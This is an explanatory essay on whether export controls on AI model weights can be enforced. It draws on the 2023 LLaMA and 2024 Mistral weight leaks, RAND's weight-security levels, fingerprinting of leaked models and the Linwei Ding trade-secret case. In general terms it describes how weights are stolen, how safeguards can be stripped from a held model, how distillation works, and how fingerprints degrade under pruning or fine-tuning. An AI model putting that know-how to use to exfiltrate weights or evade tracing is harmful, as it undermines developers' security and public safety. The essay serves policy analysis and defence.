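# Can export controls on AI model weights be enforced?

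## What a control on model weights covers and what enforcing it means

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They are stored in a computer file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. An export control is a law that requires government permission before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign places or persons. In January 2025, the United States extended its export controls to the weights of the most advanced AI models, in a rule that the next administration chose not to enforce. In June 2026, the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models. Even before these steps, critics argued that no government could enforce such a law because weights are only a file and files cross borders unseen. This objection combines claims about copying, tracing, theft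 and imitation, which affect different parts of enforcement.

### Holding the file and using the model

A model begins as an architecture, a design for a long series of mathematical operations that programmers write out in code. At that stage its answers are meaningless. Training runs large quantities of data through the model while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the answers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls on civilian goods. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that BIS singled out the weights because producing them for an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips running for several months or more, while architectures and supporting code are often public or rivals can reverse-engineer them.

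Copying a model's weights is easy compared with training the model. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes and fit on a one-terabyte portable drive.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights on their own servers or a hosting company's, and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which passes a customer's request to the model and returns the answer. The customer never holds the weights, and the developer can log or refuse requests, close the account or withdraw the model. Someone who has the weights can run the model offline, train it further and remove its safeguards, which BIS noted is easier with the weights than without them. BIS gave the example of a terrorist group that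 obtained the weights and could then have the model's full capabilities permanently.

For years, US law did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export unless technology or source code was transferred. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three BIS advisory opinions to this effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. The 2025 rule added no restriction on API use, but the June 2026 order restricted it by treating access to a model as an export. An analysis in Lawfare called it "far from clear" that the existing regulations extend that far.

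### How US export control works

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian items and "dual-use" items (those with both civilian and military uses). Its control list gives each kind of item a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The 2025 rule created ECCN 4E091 for unpublished weights. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the code, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS judges applications under a published policy, which may start from a presumption of approval or denial. It also grants standing exceptions for transactions it considers low-risk.

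Exports of items that aren't on the control list can also require a licence. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace-research institute in Stockholm, describes "catch-all" controls, which cover unlisted software and technology intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. BIS can also notify a single company, through an "is-informed" letter, that specified exports need a licence. The June 2026 order was a letter of this kind.

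Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, an export includes any shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", so uploading a weights file to a server in Frankfurt would count. Specialists call an export with no physical shipment an intangible transfer. Emails, downloads and spoken instructions are the usual examples, but whether remote access counts is disputed. The idea is decades older than AI, and *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*, in Tech Policy Press, notes that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) have long covered software, source code and the electronic transmission of unpublished technical data.

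An export can happen without anything leaving the country. When someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the law treats it as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a national laboratory in California, lists reading a specification, a conversation and hands-on training as forms of release. The rule doesn't apply to US permanent residents or people with protected status, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*, but it still covers many engineers on work visas at AI companies.

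Weights fit the older categories awkwardly. Brockmann writes that a state might control an AI model as either software or technology, and that the standard international definition of technical data includes the word "models", alongside blueprints and diagrams. Mayer Brown traces the same word in the US definition back to at least 1996, well before today's AI models. BIS resolved the question for weights in 2025 by listing them as technology.

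The EAR also excludes unclassified technology and software that is "published", which the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines as available to the public without restrictions on its further spread. Posting it on an open website is enough. Some encryption software, and files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm, stay controlled even after publication. Weights are not among these exceptions, so the EAR no longer controls a model's weights once its developer publishes them. The definition does not expressly require the owner's consent to the posting, so it is arguable whether a leaked file counts as published.

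A person who wilfully violates US export controls faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Penalties*. Without a criminal case, BIS can impose a fine of $374,474 per violation (the 2025 figure) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also deny a violator's export privileges, which makes it unlawful for other businesses to take part in that violator's export transactions. Peters, a US enforcement official quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*, considers the fines too low to deter violations and compares them with the maximum of $1.2 million per violation for military exports. A leaked file has no transaction value to double, so the fixed administrative fine would probably apply however much the model had cost to train.

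### Four claims against enforcement

Critics doubted early on that the United States could control something as easy to copy as an AI model. In autumn 2024, while the Biden administration was preparing its rule, Matthew Eitel wrote for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that the key question was how such controls "could ever be enforced". Western chips were still guiding Russian missiles and drones despite controls on physical goods, and Eitel asked how the United States could restrict the movement of "software bits and bytes", particularly open-source ones. Devin McCormick (2024), an analyst at the Libertas Institute, a think tank in Utah, had put it more strongly that August. In *Why regulating AI is a losing battle*, McCormick wrote that people can copy and distribute AI models "at the speed of light" and that no amount of customs checks can stop them. McCormick wrote of smuggling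 "a few lines of code", and although weights are actually an enormous table of numbers, the argument still holds. BIS's 2025 rule also says that a thief can send stolen weights anywhere in the world instantaneously. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, adds that controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

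Critics also complain that nobody can trace a leak or reverse it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued after the June 2026 order that export controls "can only function where physical chokepoints exist". Inspectors follow serial numbers, assess storage facilities and visit sites to confirm that an item is where it should be. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that a model running as a cloud service has no inventory, storage facility or site for them to check. This is a better argument about API access than about weights, because a weights file sits in a data centre that someone can inspect, and the 2025 rule attached security conditions to such places. It also isn't obvious that cloud access is harder to control than weights, although *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos*, also in Tech Policy Press, suggests it may be. Anthropic switched off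 both of its models for every user within hours of the order, and no developer can do that to a file on someone else's disk. Critics who say a leak is irreversible can cite BIS itself, which wrote that after even one diversion it would be difficult to stop a set of weights from spreading across the world.

When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its head, Mark Zuckerberg, made the best-known statement about theft of model weights. He said that America's adversaries are great at espionage and that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy". Zuckerberg had a stake in the matter, because Meta published the weights of its Llama models and opposed controls on them. His remark supported that position, since keeping models closed achieves little if spies will take them anyway. McCormick quoted it a month later as evidence that export restrictions are futile. Export controls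 can still work against theft, but mainly through the duties they place on whoever holds the weights, since thieves don't apply for licences.

The newest claim is that a rival may not need a model's weights, because it can gain some of the model's abilities by training its own, weaker model on the stronger one's outputs. This is called distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that the technique avoids companies' defences against weight theft because it "does not require access to the model's weights". CNAS wants new measures against distillation. How much a distiller gains is in dispute. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), holds that the technique helps attackers approximate frontier abilities through API access alone, but it also reports that a stronger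 model's outputs do not always improve the model trained on them. LawAI, a legal research institute, objects to the word "theft", since the distiller never sees inside the model. For the same reason, a company that distils a model through its API does not break a control on weights, because it has not moved a controlled file. If distillation works well enough, a government could enforce its weights control perfectly and still fail to keep the model's abilities within the country.

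### Five tasks

People who call a control unenforceable may have any of five tasks in mind.

1. **Preventing the transfer.** The file stays where it is because the holder obeys the licence rule and because its security keeps out intruders and dishonest employees.
2. **Detecting it.** Someone has to notice that a copy has left, and this is harder than with goods because the original is still in place. Brockmann writes that intangible transfers are much less visible to the authorities, who must rely on methods such as specialised audits with digital forensics.
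3. **Identifying who did it.** A file on a public website proves that a leak happened, and it may carry no sign of who posted it.
4. **Punishing them.** This takes evidence that will stand up, and a culprit within reach. A government may never get hold of a foreign intelligence officer, whereas a company that depends on American suppliers has a good deal to lose from a denial order.
5. **Limiting the damage.** After a transfer, a government or developer can still try to have copies taken down, or to keep the recipient from the chips it needs to run the model.

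The copying claim is mostly about prevention and damage, and the theft claim about prevention. The complaint about tracing concerns detection, identification and damage. Distillation is not on the list because it involves no transfer of weights.

A case from the ordinary trade in goods shows that enforcement can succeed at some of these tasks and fail at others. In February 2026 the camera maker Teledyne FLIR and two affiliates settled 19 alleged violations, dating from 2017 to 2024, that involved thermal imaging cameras (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million for Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports*, 2026). On BIS's account, prevention had failed repeatedly. BIS did not have to detect the violations or identify the violator, because the company reported its own conduct. The fine came to roughly $53,000 per alleged violation, but a fine does not recover the cameras.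 Firms that want to keep exporting also have a reason to report themselves, which an anonymous leaker or a foreign spy does not.

### How much success to ask for

Enforcement of any of these tasks can be judged by a strict standard, under which no transfer gets through, or a looser one, under which fewer get through or they arrive later than they otherwise would. BIS used both in the same rule. It justified a presumption against granting licences by writing that the risks from "even one case of diversion" were extreme, but for the licence requirement itself it promised only to make access "significantly more difficult" for the countries it was worried about. It left models behind the frontier uncontrolled because it expected foreign developers to keep producing more powerful models.

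Critics also judge controls by different standards, usually without saying so. Eitel's example of Russian drones shows goods getting through, which counts against a control meant to let nothing through. McCormick accepts that hardware bans "may slow down some aspects of AI development" but still calls them ineffective. A 2026 critique in Lawfare instead objects that the gap between American and Chinese AI had narrowed after three years of chip controls. That objection concerns delay, so evidence about how much the controls slowed China could answer it.

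The appropriate standard may depend on the adversary. A terrorist group needs only one copy of one sufficiently capable model, which it can keep indefinitely. A state that competes at the frontier needs each new generation of models soon after it appears, so a year's delay may set it back even if all the weights eventually leak.

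## The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights in 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (another name for weights). Meta wanted researchers to study the models without releasing them to everyone. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) invited academics, industry laboratories and people in government and civil society anywhere in the world to apply for access, which Meta would grant case by case under a noncommercial licence.

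The announcement didn't explain how Meta would vet applicants or how many it expected to approve. An earlier Meta model, OPT-175B, gives some idea of the scale. Less than three months after announcing that model, Meta had received access requests from more than 4,500 people and institutions and had approved 668 entities in 49 countries (Meta, 2022).

On 3 March, about a week after Meta began giving approved applicants access to LLaMA, someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A torrent lets people download a large file in pieces from one another's computers, so there is no central server to switch off. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* quoted an engineer, Matthew Di Ferrante, who had compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and found that they matched. Meta would not discuss the source of the leak, and said only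 that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". Someone also filed a request to add the torrent link to LLaMA's official page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* interpreted this as mockery of the application process.

Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts on GitHub as shawwn, has described what happened next. Presser found the torrent slow to download and looked through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained the leaker's own download link from Meta, which still worked. Presser publicized the link, and Meta disabled it within about two hours. Ninety minutes later, Presser had copied all the files to a commercial storage service that charges nothing for downloads and had set a download script to fetch them from there.

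Meta responded to the leak with copyright claims. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported takedown requests within days of the leak and noted that one user's repository had already gone offline. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice against Presser's repository, and GitHub applied it to the whole network of 403 repositories forked from it. Presser's repository contained a script for downloading the weights, and removing it did not affect the torrent.

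Meanwhile, people were building on the models. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, software for running LLaMA on ordinary computers. A Stanford team trained the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions, creating Alpaca, but withheld its weights while it talked to Meta, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Takedowns and licence terms worked on people like these, who were identifiable and had employers. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, quoted in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, thought Meta had ended up in the worst position of all, because the general public still had little access to the model but it was "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out".

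In June two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the release's "seemingly minimal protections". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, by what criteria, and what it had done to track the copies (US Senate, 2023). They thought Meta should have expected the leak. Meta had little reason to track down copies of the leaked model after 18 July, when it released Llama 2 and let anyone who accepted its licence download the weights, in many cases for commercial use.

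The case is therefore good evidence that a company cannot use copyright notices to recall leaked weights, but weaker evidence about what a government could do, because no export control on weights existed in 2023. It is hard to see what an agency would have added, though, since the large sites complied with Meta anyway and the people sharing the torrent were scattered and mostly anonymous. Under the US rules on published technology, the posting might even have ended any control on the weights.

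### The Mistral leak of January 2024

Ten months later, a model from the French company Mistral leaked in a similar way. A link to a file called "miqu-1-70b" appeared on 4chan, and The Decoder reported that in most early tests by users the model equalled or beat Mixtral, the best model whose weights Mistral had published. According to VentureBeat, some users suspected that Mistral itself had covertly leaked the model, because the company was known for releasing models without fanfare.

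On 31 January 2024, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed the company's leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" in a post reproduced by TechBriefly (2024). The file was a compressed and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had built on Llama 2 and, in Mensch's words, "distributed quite openly". Unlike Meta, Mistral said publicly where its leak came from, though Mensch did not name the customer or the employee in his post.

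In both cases the weights had already left the developer's control when they leaked. Neither leak needed an intruder.

### What the size of the file proves

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. LLaMA's largest model has 65 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 130 gigabytes. The four models together have about 118 billion parameters, so they should take up about 236 gigabytes. Presser measured the full download at 235 gigabytes, and it took 98 minutes, an average of 40 megabytes a second.

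Newer models are much larger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to NVIDIA's page for the model. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which a link carrying 10 gigabits a second would transfer in about 37 minutes. The published files are smaller, at 1.56 terabytes according to the cloud company Hyperstack, because Moonshot stores most of the parameters in about half a byte each.

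| Model and storage | File size | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at Presser's 40 megabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B, 2 bytes per parameter | 130 GB | 1 min 44 s | 54 min |
| 2.8 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 2.8 TB | 37 min | 19 hours |
| Kimi K3 as published | 1.56 TB | 21 min | 11 hours |

These times assume that the link runs at full speed throughout. Even so, they show that frontier models are not too big to move. A model more than forty times the size of LLaMA's largest would take about an hour to transfer over a fast link, and a day over an ordinary connection.

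The arithmetic assumes that somebody can already read the file and send it out, which is the hard part at a well-guarded company. Even if the transfer is short, a monitoring system can notice several terabytes leaving a server that normally sends out text. A data centre can also cap its outgoing traffic. At a thousandth of the assumed speed, the transfer would take 26 days instead of 37 minutes. The 2025 US rule included limits on output rates.

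People who had the file also couldn't necessarily run it. In March 2023 Stella Biderman of the research lab EleutherAI told The Verge that computing demands would be the "number one constraint" on using LLaMA, because most people didn't own the hardware for the largest version. The hardware requirements soon fell. Presser's page quotes a user who stored each parameter in one byte instead of two and ran the 65-billion-parameter model on a single rented data-centre chip for $1.50 an hour.

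Running Kimi K3 requires a cluster of chips. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's account, describes running it on two servers with eight NVIDIA chips each and about 103 gigabytes of weights on every chip. Hyperstack used 32 older chips, at a rental price of $64 an hour. Most hobbyists can't afford that, but it is cheap for a company, a well-funded criminal group, or any state. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a chip shortage that would stop a country from training an advanced model may not stop it from running a leaked one, though it would still limit how many people could use the model at once.

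### Tracing a leaked copy

The simplest evidence for identifying a leaker is a log of who downloaded what. Presser thought Meta had sent each approved applicant a personal link and could find the leaker by comparing the link in the torrent with its list. If so, Meta may have known within days whose link it was, though no name seems to have become public. But a link identifies only an account, which a colleague may have borrowed or an intruder may have stolen.

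A developer can also give every recipient a slightly different copy. For example, it might train each customer's copy to answer a secret prompt with a different phrase. When a file turns up online, the developer tries the prompt and matches the answer to a customer. Mensch's word "watermarked" may refer to something like this, but the post doesn't say that the mark led Mistral to the employee. But two recipients who compare their copies can see where the files differ, and marking every copy takes work. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) tries to reduce that work by generating the changes to the weights from a text description.

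Researchers usually call such marks fingerprints, and they use the same word for features that a model already has, such as patterns in its internal calculations. A natural fingerprint can show that a suspect model descends from LLaMA. But several hundred recipients received the same model, with the same natural fingerprint, so the developer would need a different mark in each copy or good logs to identify who leaked it.

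Either sort of fingerprint is useful only if it survives changes to the model. A leaker, or someone who downloads the leak, may fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples), quantise it (store each weight less precisely), prune it (delete some of the weights) or merge it with another model. Tests from 2025 and 2026 give mixed results:

- **Fine-tuning.** *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares natural fingerprints on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. Its own method stayed close to 1 on every fine-tuned model, while two methods based on the weights themselves dropped clearly on some. With added marks, *Prompt2Fingerprint* reports that most models kept theirs after fine-tuning on two datasets. *EverTracer* (2025), which compares several kinds of added mark, uses a score of 0% for those it could no longer verify after further training.
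- **Quantisation.** The marks in *Prompt2Fingerprint* still worked after this kind of compression. *From Construction to Injection* (2025) treats storage at 8 and 4 bits per weight as a standard test, which is sensible, since the leaked Mistral file was itself quantised.
- **Pruning.** *CTCC* (2025) deleted 10% and 20% of the weights and found that an older method, ProFLingo, resisted this poorly, although it had coped better with merging and fine-tuning. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) sets a harder test, at up to 50%.
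- **Merging.** *EverTracer* reports that its mark withstood four ways of merging better than its rivals did. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) tests mixtures in which the marked model has a weight of only 0.1, against 0.9 for the other.

These results don't give a single survival rate, because each team chose its own models and attacks. Most of the attacks are also fairly mild. The largest of the three fine-tuning sets in *CTCC* had 52,000 examples, and a determined group could use far more. But *CTCC* also found that deleting more weights made the model worse at predicting text, so a leaker who deletes enough to destroy a mark may also damage the abilities that made the model worth leaking.

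The larger problem is getting access to the suspected copy. An investigator needs either the file or a way to query the model, which is easy when the file is on 4chan or a company sells access to the model. If a foreign laboratory runs the model privately, the investigator has neither, and even a perfect fingerprint would not help.

### From hundreds of holders to one

Critics of export controls are right that nobody can recall weights once they are public, but how likely weights are to leak depends heavily on who has them.

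A leak becomes more likely as more people receive the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a model, independently of the others. With 668 recipients, the number Meta had approved for OPT-175B, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^668, or about 49%. With ten recipients it is about 1%. The real probabilities are unknown and surely vary from person to person, but Meta's method of release was very poorly suited to secrecy. The recipients worked for other organisations in many countries, on computers that Meta didn't control. They had little to fear beyond the consequences of breaching the licence, and many people in the field thought that the weights should be open.

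A company that keeps its weights to itself avoids much of this risk, but the risk that remains depends on how many people can copy the file. They may include hundreds of engineers and the staff of any outside company that hosts the model. The company can limit who has access, record each copy and threaten to fire anyone who leaks the file. An export control can add the threat of prison and require hosts to take the same precautions. None of these measures was in place for LLaMA, so its leak is little evidence of how well they would work. Mistral's case is a little closer, because one employee of a trusted customer was enough to cause the leak.

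No confirmed public leak of a closed frontier model's weights appears to have occurred in 2025 or 2026. This fits the view that companies holding their own weights can keep them off the internet, at least for a few years. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has copied the weights secretly. The person who leaked LLaMA posted it so that others could have it, whereas a spy who copied a frontier model would have good reason to keep quiet.

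## Theft of weights and secrets from AI companies

The most detailed public study of how someone could steal a model's weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, from RAND, a research institute in California. It describes 38 methods of attack in nine categories, most of which would be familiar to a bank or a defence contractor. An attacker can run unauthorised code on the company's machines, log in with stolen credentials, defeat the access controls, or find a less secure copy of the weights. Attackers can also eavesdrop on networks, break into buildings, tamper with a supplier's products, or bribe and blackmail staff. Only one category is specific to AI, and it includes exploiting flaws in machine-learning software and trying to copy a model through its answers.

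The report also defines five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one before.

| Security level | Attacker it should usually stop | Resources assumed for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
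| 4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. SecurityWeek, summarising the report, wrote that current methods were unlikely to secure future models that must interact with the internet, as nearly all commercial models do.

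Zuckerberg's remark that stealing models is "relatively easy" is true of some thieves and some companies. Any competent criminal gang could steal the weights of a company at level 2. At level 4, only a handful of states could expect to succeed, and each would have to make the theft a priority. The size of the file may protect it less than it seems to. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that a thief can compress stolen weights well below their working size. Other research shows that monitoring a model's outputs can reveal hidden leakage.

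### Where the companies say they stand

Anthropic began applying a stricter security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company described more than a hundred security controls. For example, two people had to approve access to the weights, and Anthropic had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held them. It intended the standard to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most other attackers, but expressly excluded sophisticated insiders and governments that specifically target the company.

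Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends level 2 for a model that could give serious help to someone building a weapon of mass destruction, and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations don't mean that Google's servers meet either level today. Neither company claimed to be at level 5.

Outsiders can't easily check such statements. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 people from industry, government and research what the field most needed. A national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first in importance. Protocols for auditing the security of AI companies ranked seventh and a tamper-resistant hardware module for holding weights eighth, both still to be developed. The paper says AI companies face state threats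 "that exceed what any single company can address alone". Several of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI laboratories, and they disclose that their recommendations could enlarge its market. But the view that companies cannot resist a determined state on their own matches RAND's earlier judgement and Anthropic's own exclusions.

### What Linwei Ding took

The best-documented theft from a leading AI company was of confidential files about hardware and software, not model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and May 2023. They covered the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems for running other companies'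 chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Such files could help a competitor train models more efficiently, but would not give it a trained model.

Prosecutors said Google's safeguards included guards, cameras, two-factor logins, software that monitored data leaving the network, and an alert for employees whose badge and laptop appeared in different places. Ding pasted text and screenshots into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed the identifying details the monitoring software relied on, according to The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business. The location alert also failed in December 2023, when an intern swiped Ding's badge at the office while he was in China and Google did not notice that his laptop was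 connecting from abroad.

By then Ding was running his own start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to build software for AI supercomputers. Google did not know about the company. That month its security staff noticed 66 new uploads, and on 8 December an investigator called Ding, who was in China. Ding said he had no other job and signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator then closed the case.

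Three weeks later an outsider told Google that Ding, acting as Zhisuan's chief executive, had presented the company to investors in Beijing. Google suspended his access, searched the record of his past activity and found the uploads, the first of which was nineteen months old. Google's systems had recorded that upload at the time, but they log about six million uploads and downloads a day, and nobody had looked at it. Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents searched Ding's house the next morning, a day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

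### Charges, verdict and sentence

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they raised the number to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, a more serious offence that requires proof that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him on all fourteen counts. In the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

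On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions but let the trade-secret ones stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Chhabria found no sign that Ding meant to hand secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. He said the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

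Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison. Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss and citing the judge's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product (MLex (2026), *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*). On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to a year less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

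### Which enforcement tasks the law performed

Stealing trade secrets was already a federal crime when Ding made his first upload, and his employment contract also forbade it, but neither prevented the theft. The authorities did not detect it. It was discovered because of an outside tip and the company's willingness to search its own logs. Ding was then easy to identify because the files had gone from his work laptop to an account he controlled.

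The FBI could then search a house, seize devices and get a warrant for the contents of Ding's accounts, none of which Google could do on its own. Those powers may have limited the damage. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the documents to anybody. However, an executive at MiraclePlus, the Chinese start-up incubator that backed him, did watch a demonstration video in which, prosecutors alleged, Ding explained technology that Google had built. Ding had also spent weeks in China in late 2023, and a search in California could not rule out that he had left a copy in China.

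Ding was punished, but less severely than the announcements of the case had suggested. If he had caught his flight on 7 January, the United States would have had no practical way to bring him back to face punishment, because it has no extradition treaty with China.

Prosecutors never charged an export offence, although the Commerce Department helped to investigate and the deputy attorney general, in the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, spoke of people who siphon off technology "for unlawful export". To bring such a charge, they would have had to show that controlled technology went abroad or to a foreign person without a required licence.

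The case does not show how easily an employee could take weights. Ding could copy his many small documents a page at a time, but a frontier model is a single object of a terabyte or more that nobody can paste into a notes application. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) likewise describes know-how as harder to protect than weights, because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can pass in a brief conversation. Ding seems to have seen a legal distinction between documents and knowledge. When the head of another Chinese start-up asked him in 2022 whether Google's internal library was confidential, he replied that the documents were, but that knowledge was not once one had left the job.

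Public cases like Ding's probably make detection look better than it is, because they over-represent careless thieves. Ding told investors in a public presentation that he had helped to develop Google's computing platform, and somebody in a position to warn Google found out. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who follows Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that other cases have similar features, "but not quite as blatantly".

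### Thieves do not apply for licences

McCormick quoted Zuckerberg to argue against export restrictions. The reasoning was roughly that someone who steals weights has already decided to break the law and won't apply for a licence. A licensing rule would therefore keep honest companies from selling abroad without stopping the spies it was aimed at.

A possible ten years in prison did not deter Ding, so a licence requirement is unlikely to have stopped him. But a licensing rule could still help against theft, because it also binds the people a thief has to steal from. Defenders of controls can argue that it might impose security duties on lawful holders, reduce the number of places that hold copies, and penalise whoever receives the stolen file.

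A government can refuse to let weights go to a data centre that doesn't meet its security conditions, as the 2025 US rule did. Companies already have a strong commercial reason to guard their weights, so a duty to do so is useful only if it makes them do more than they otherwise would. There is a good argument that it can, because a developer whose model is stolen loses some business, while the harm from a hostile state or a criminal group having the model falls mostly on other people. Gekker and colleagues therefore call for public investment in security measures that companies "cannot justify commercially".

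But Google's experience shows that a list of required measures guarantees little. Google had nearly everything an inspector would have asked for, including an alert designed to detect the way Ding misused his badge, and it could have passed an inspection in 2022 while his uploads were under way. A useful duty would have to cover whether the measures work, through simulated attacks or a requirement to investigate alerts properly. The field still lacks agreed methods for auditing AI companies.

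Export law also has a gap where it would matter most, in the security of a developer's original copy of its weights. The law's duties apply only to exports, and a developer that keeps its weights on its own servers in the United States and gives no foreign person access to them may not be exporting anything. If so, conditions on export licences would not govern how it secures that copy. To protect it, a government would need another law, or would have to make permission to export depend on the company's security at home.

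RAND advised developers to keep weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and to cut the number of people with access. A licensing rule tends to limit the number of sites, because every new foreign site needs permission. Each site that closes removes some employees who might be bribed and some servers that a criminal might find by chance. But a state can choose its target, so the security of the weakest site matters more than the number of sites. Suppose a developer's own servers are at security level 4 and ten foreign hosts are at level 3. Cutting the hosts from ten to one leaves a state with almost as good a chance of stealing the weights, since it needs only one weak site. Removing the last host, or raising it to level 4, would reduce that chance much more.

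The United States has already tried to penalise recipients of stolen secrets in Ding's case, under a law unrelated to licences. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act lets the president sanction foreign companies that knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets. The Act requires at least five penalties from a list that includes placement on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties to whom exports are restricted (text on govinfo). The government first used the Act in February 2026, against a Russian broker of stolen trade secrets and two companies (King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026)).

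On 19 October the United States sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to it. The notice, OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), blocks the property of the listed investment funds, bans payments involving them that pass through US jurisdiction, and forbids Americans to invest significant sums in them. These restrictions may hurt an investment fund badly, and other Chinese investors may now look more closely at founders who boast about work they did at Google. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified countermeasures, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

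The sanctions came almost 34 months after Google discovered the theft, which is a long time in AI. They targeted companies whose names were known only because Ding had publicised his venture. Sanctions like these also do little harm to an organisation with no American money, customers or suppliers, such as a foreign intelligence agency.

Trade-secret law already penalises thieves and recipients, but a control on weights could add, among other things, a simpler charge. The espionage case against Ding collapsed over whether he meant to benefit the Chinese government. With a control in place, prosecutors would have to prove that an engineer knowingly sent the weights to Beijing without a licence, but not whom he meant to benefit or that the file was a trade secret. The maximum sentence would be 20 years instead of 10.

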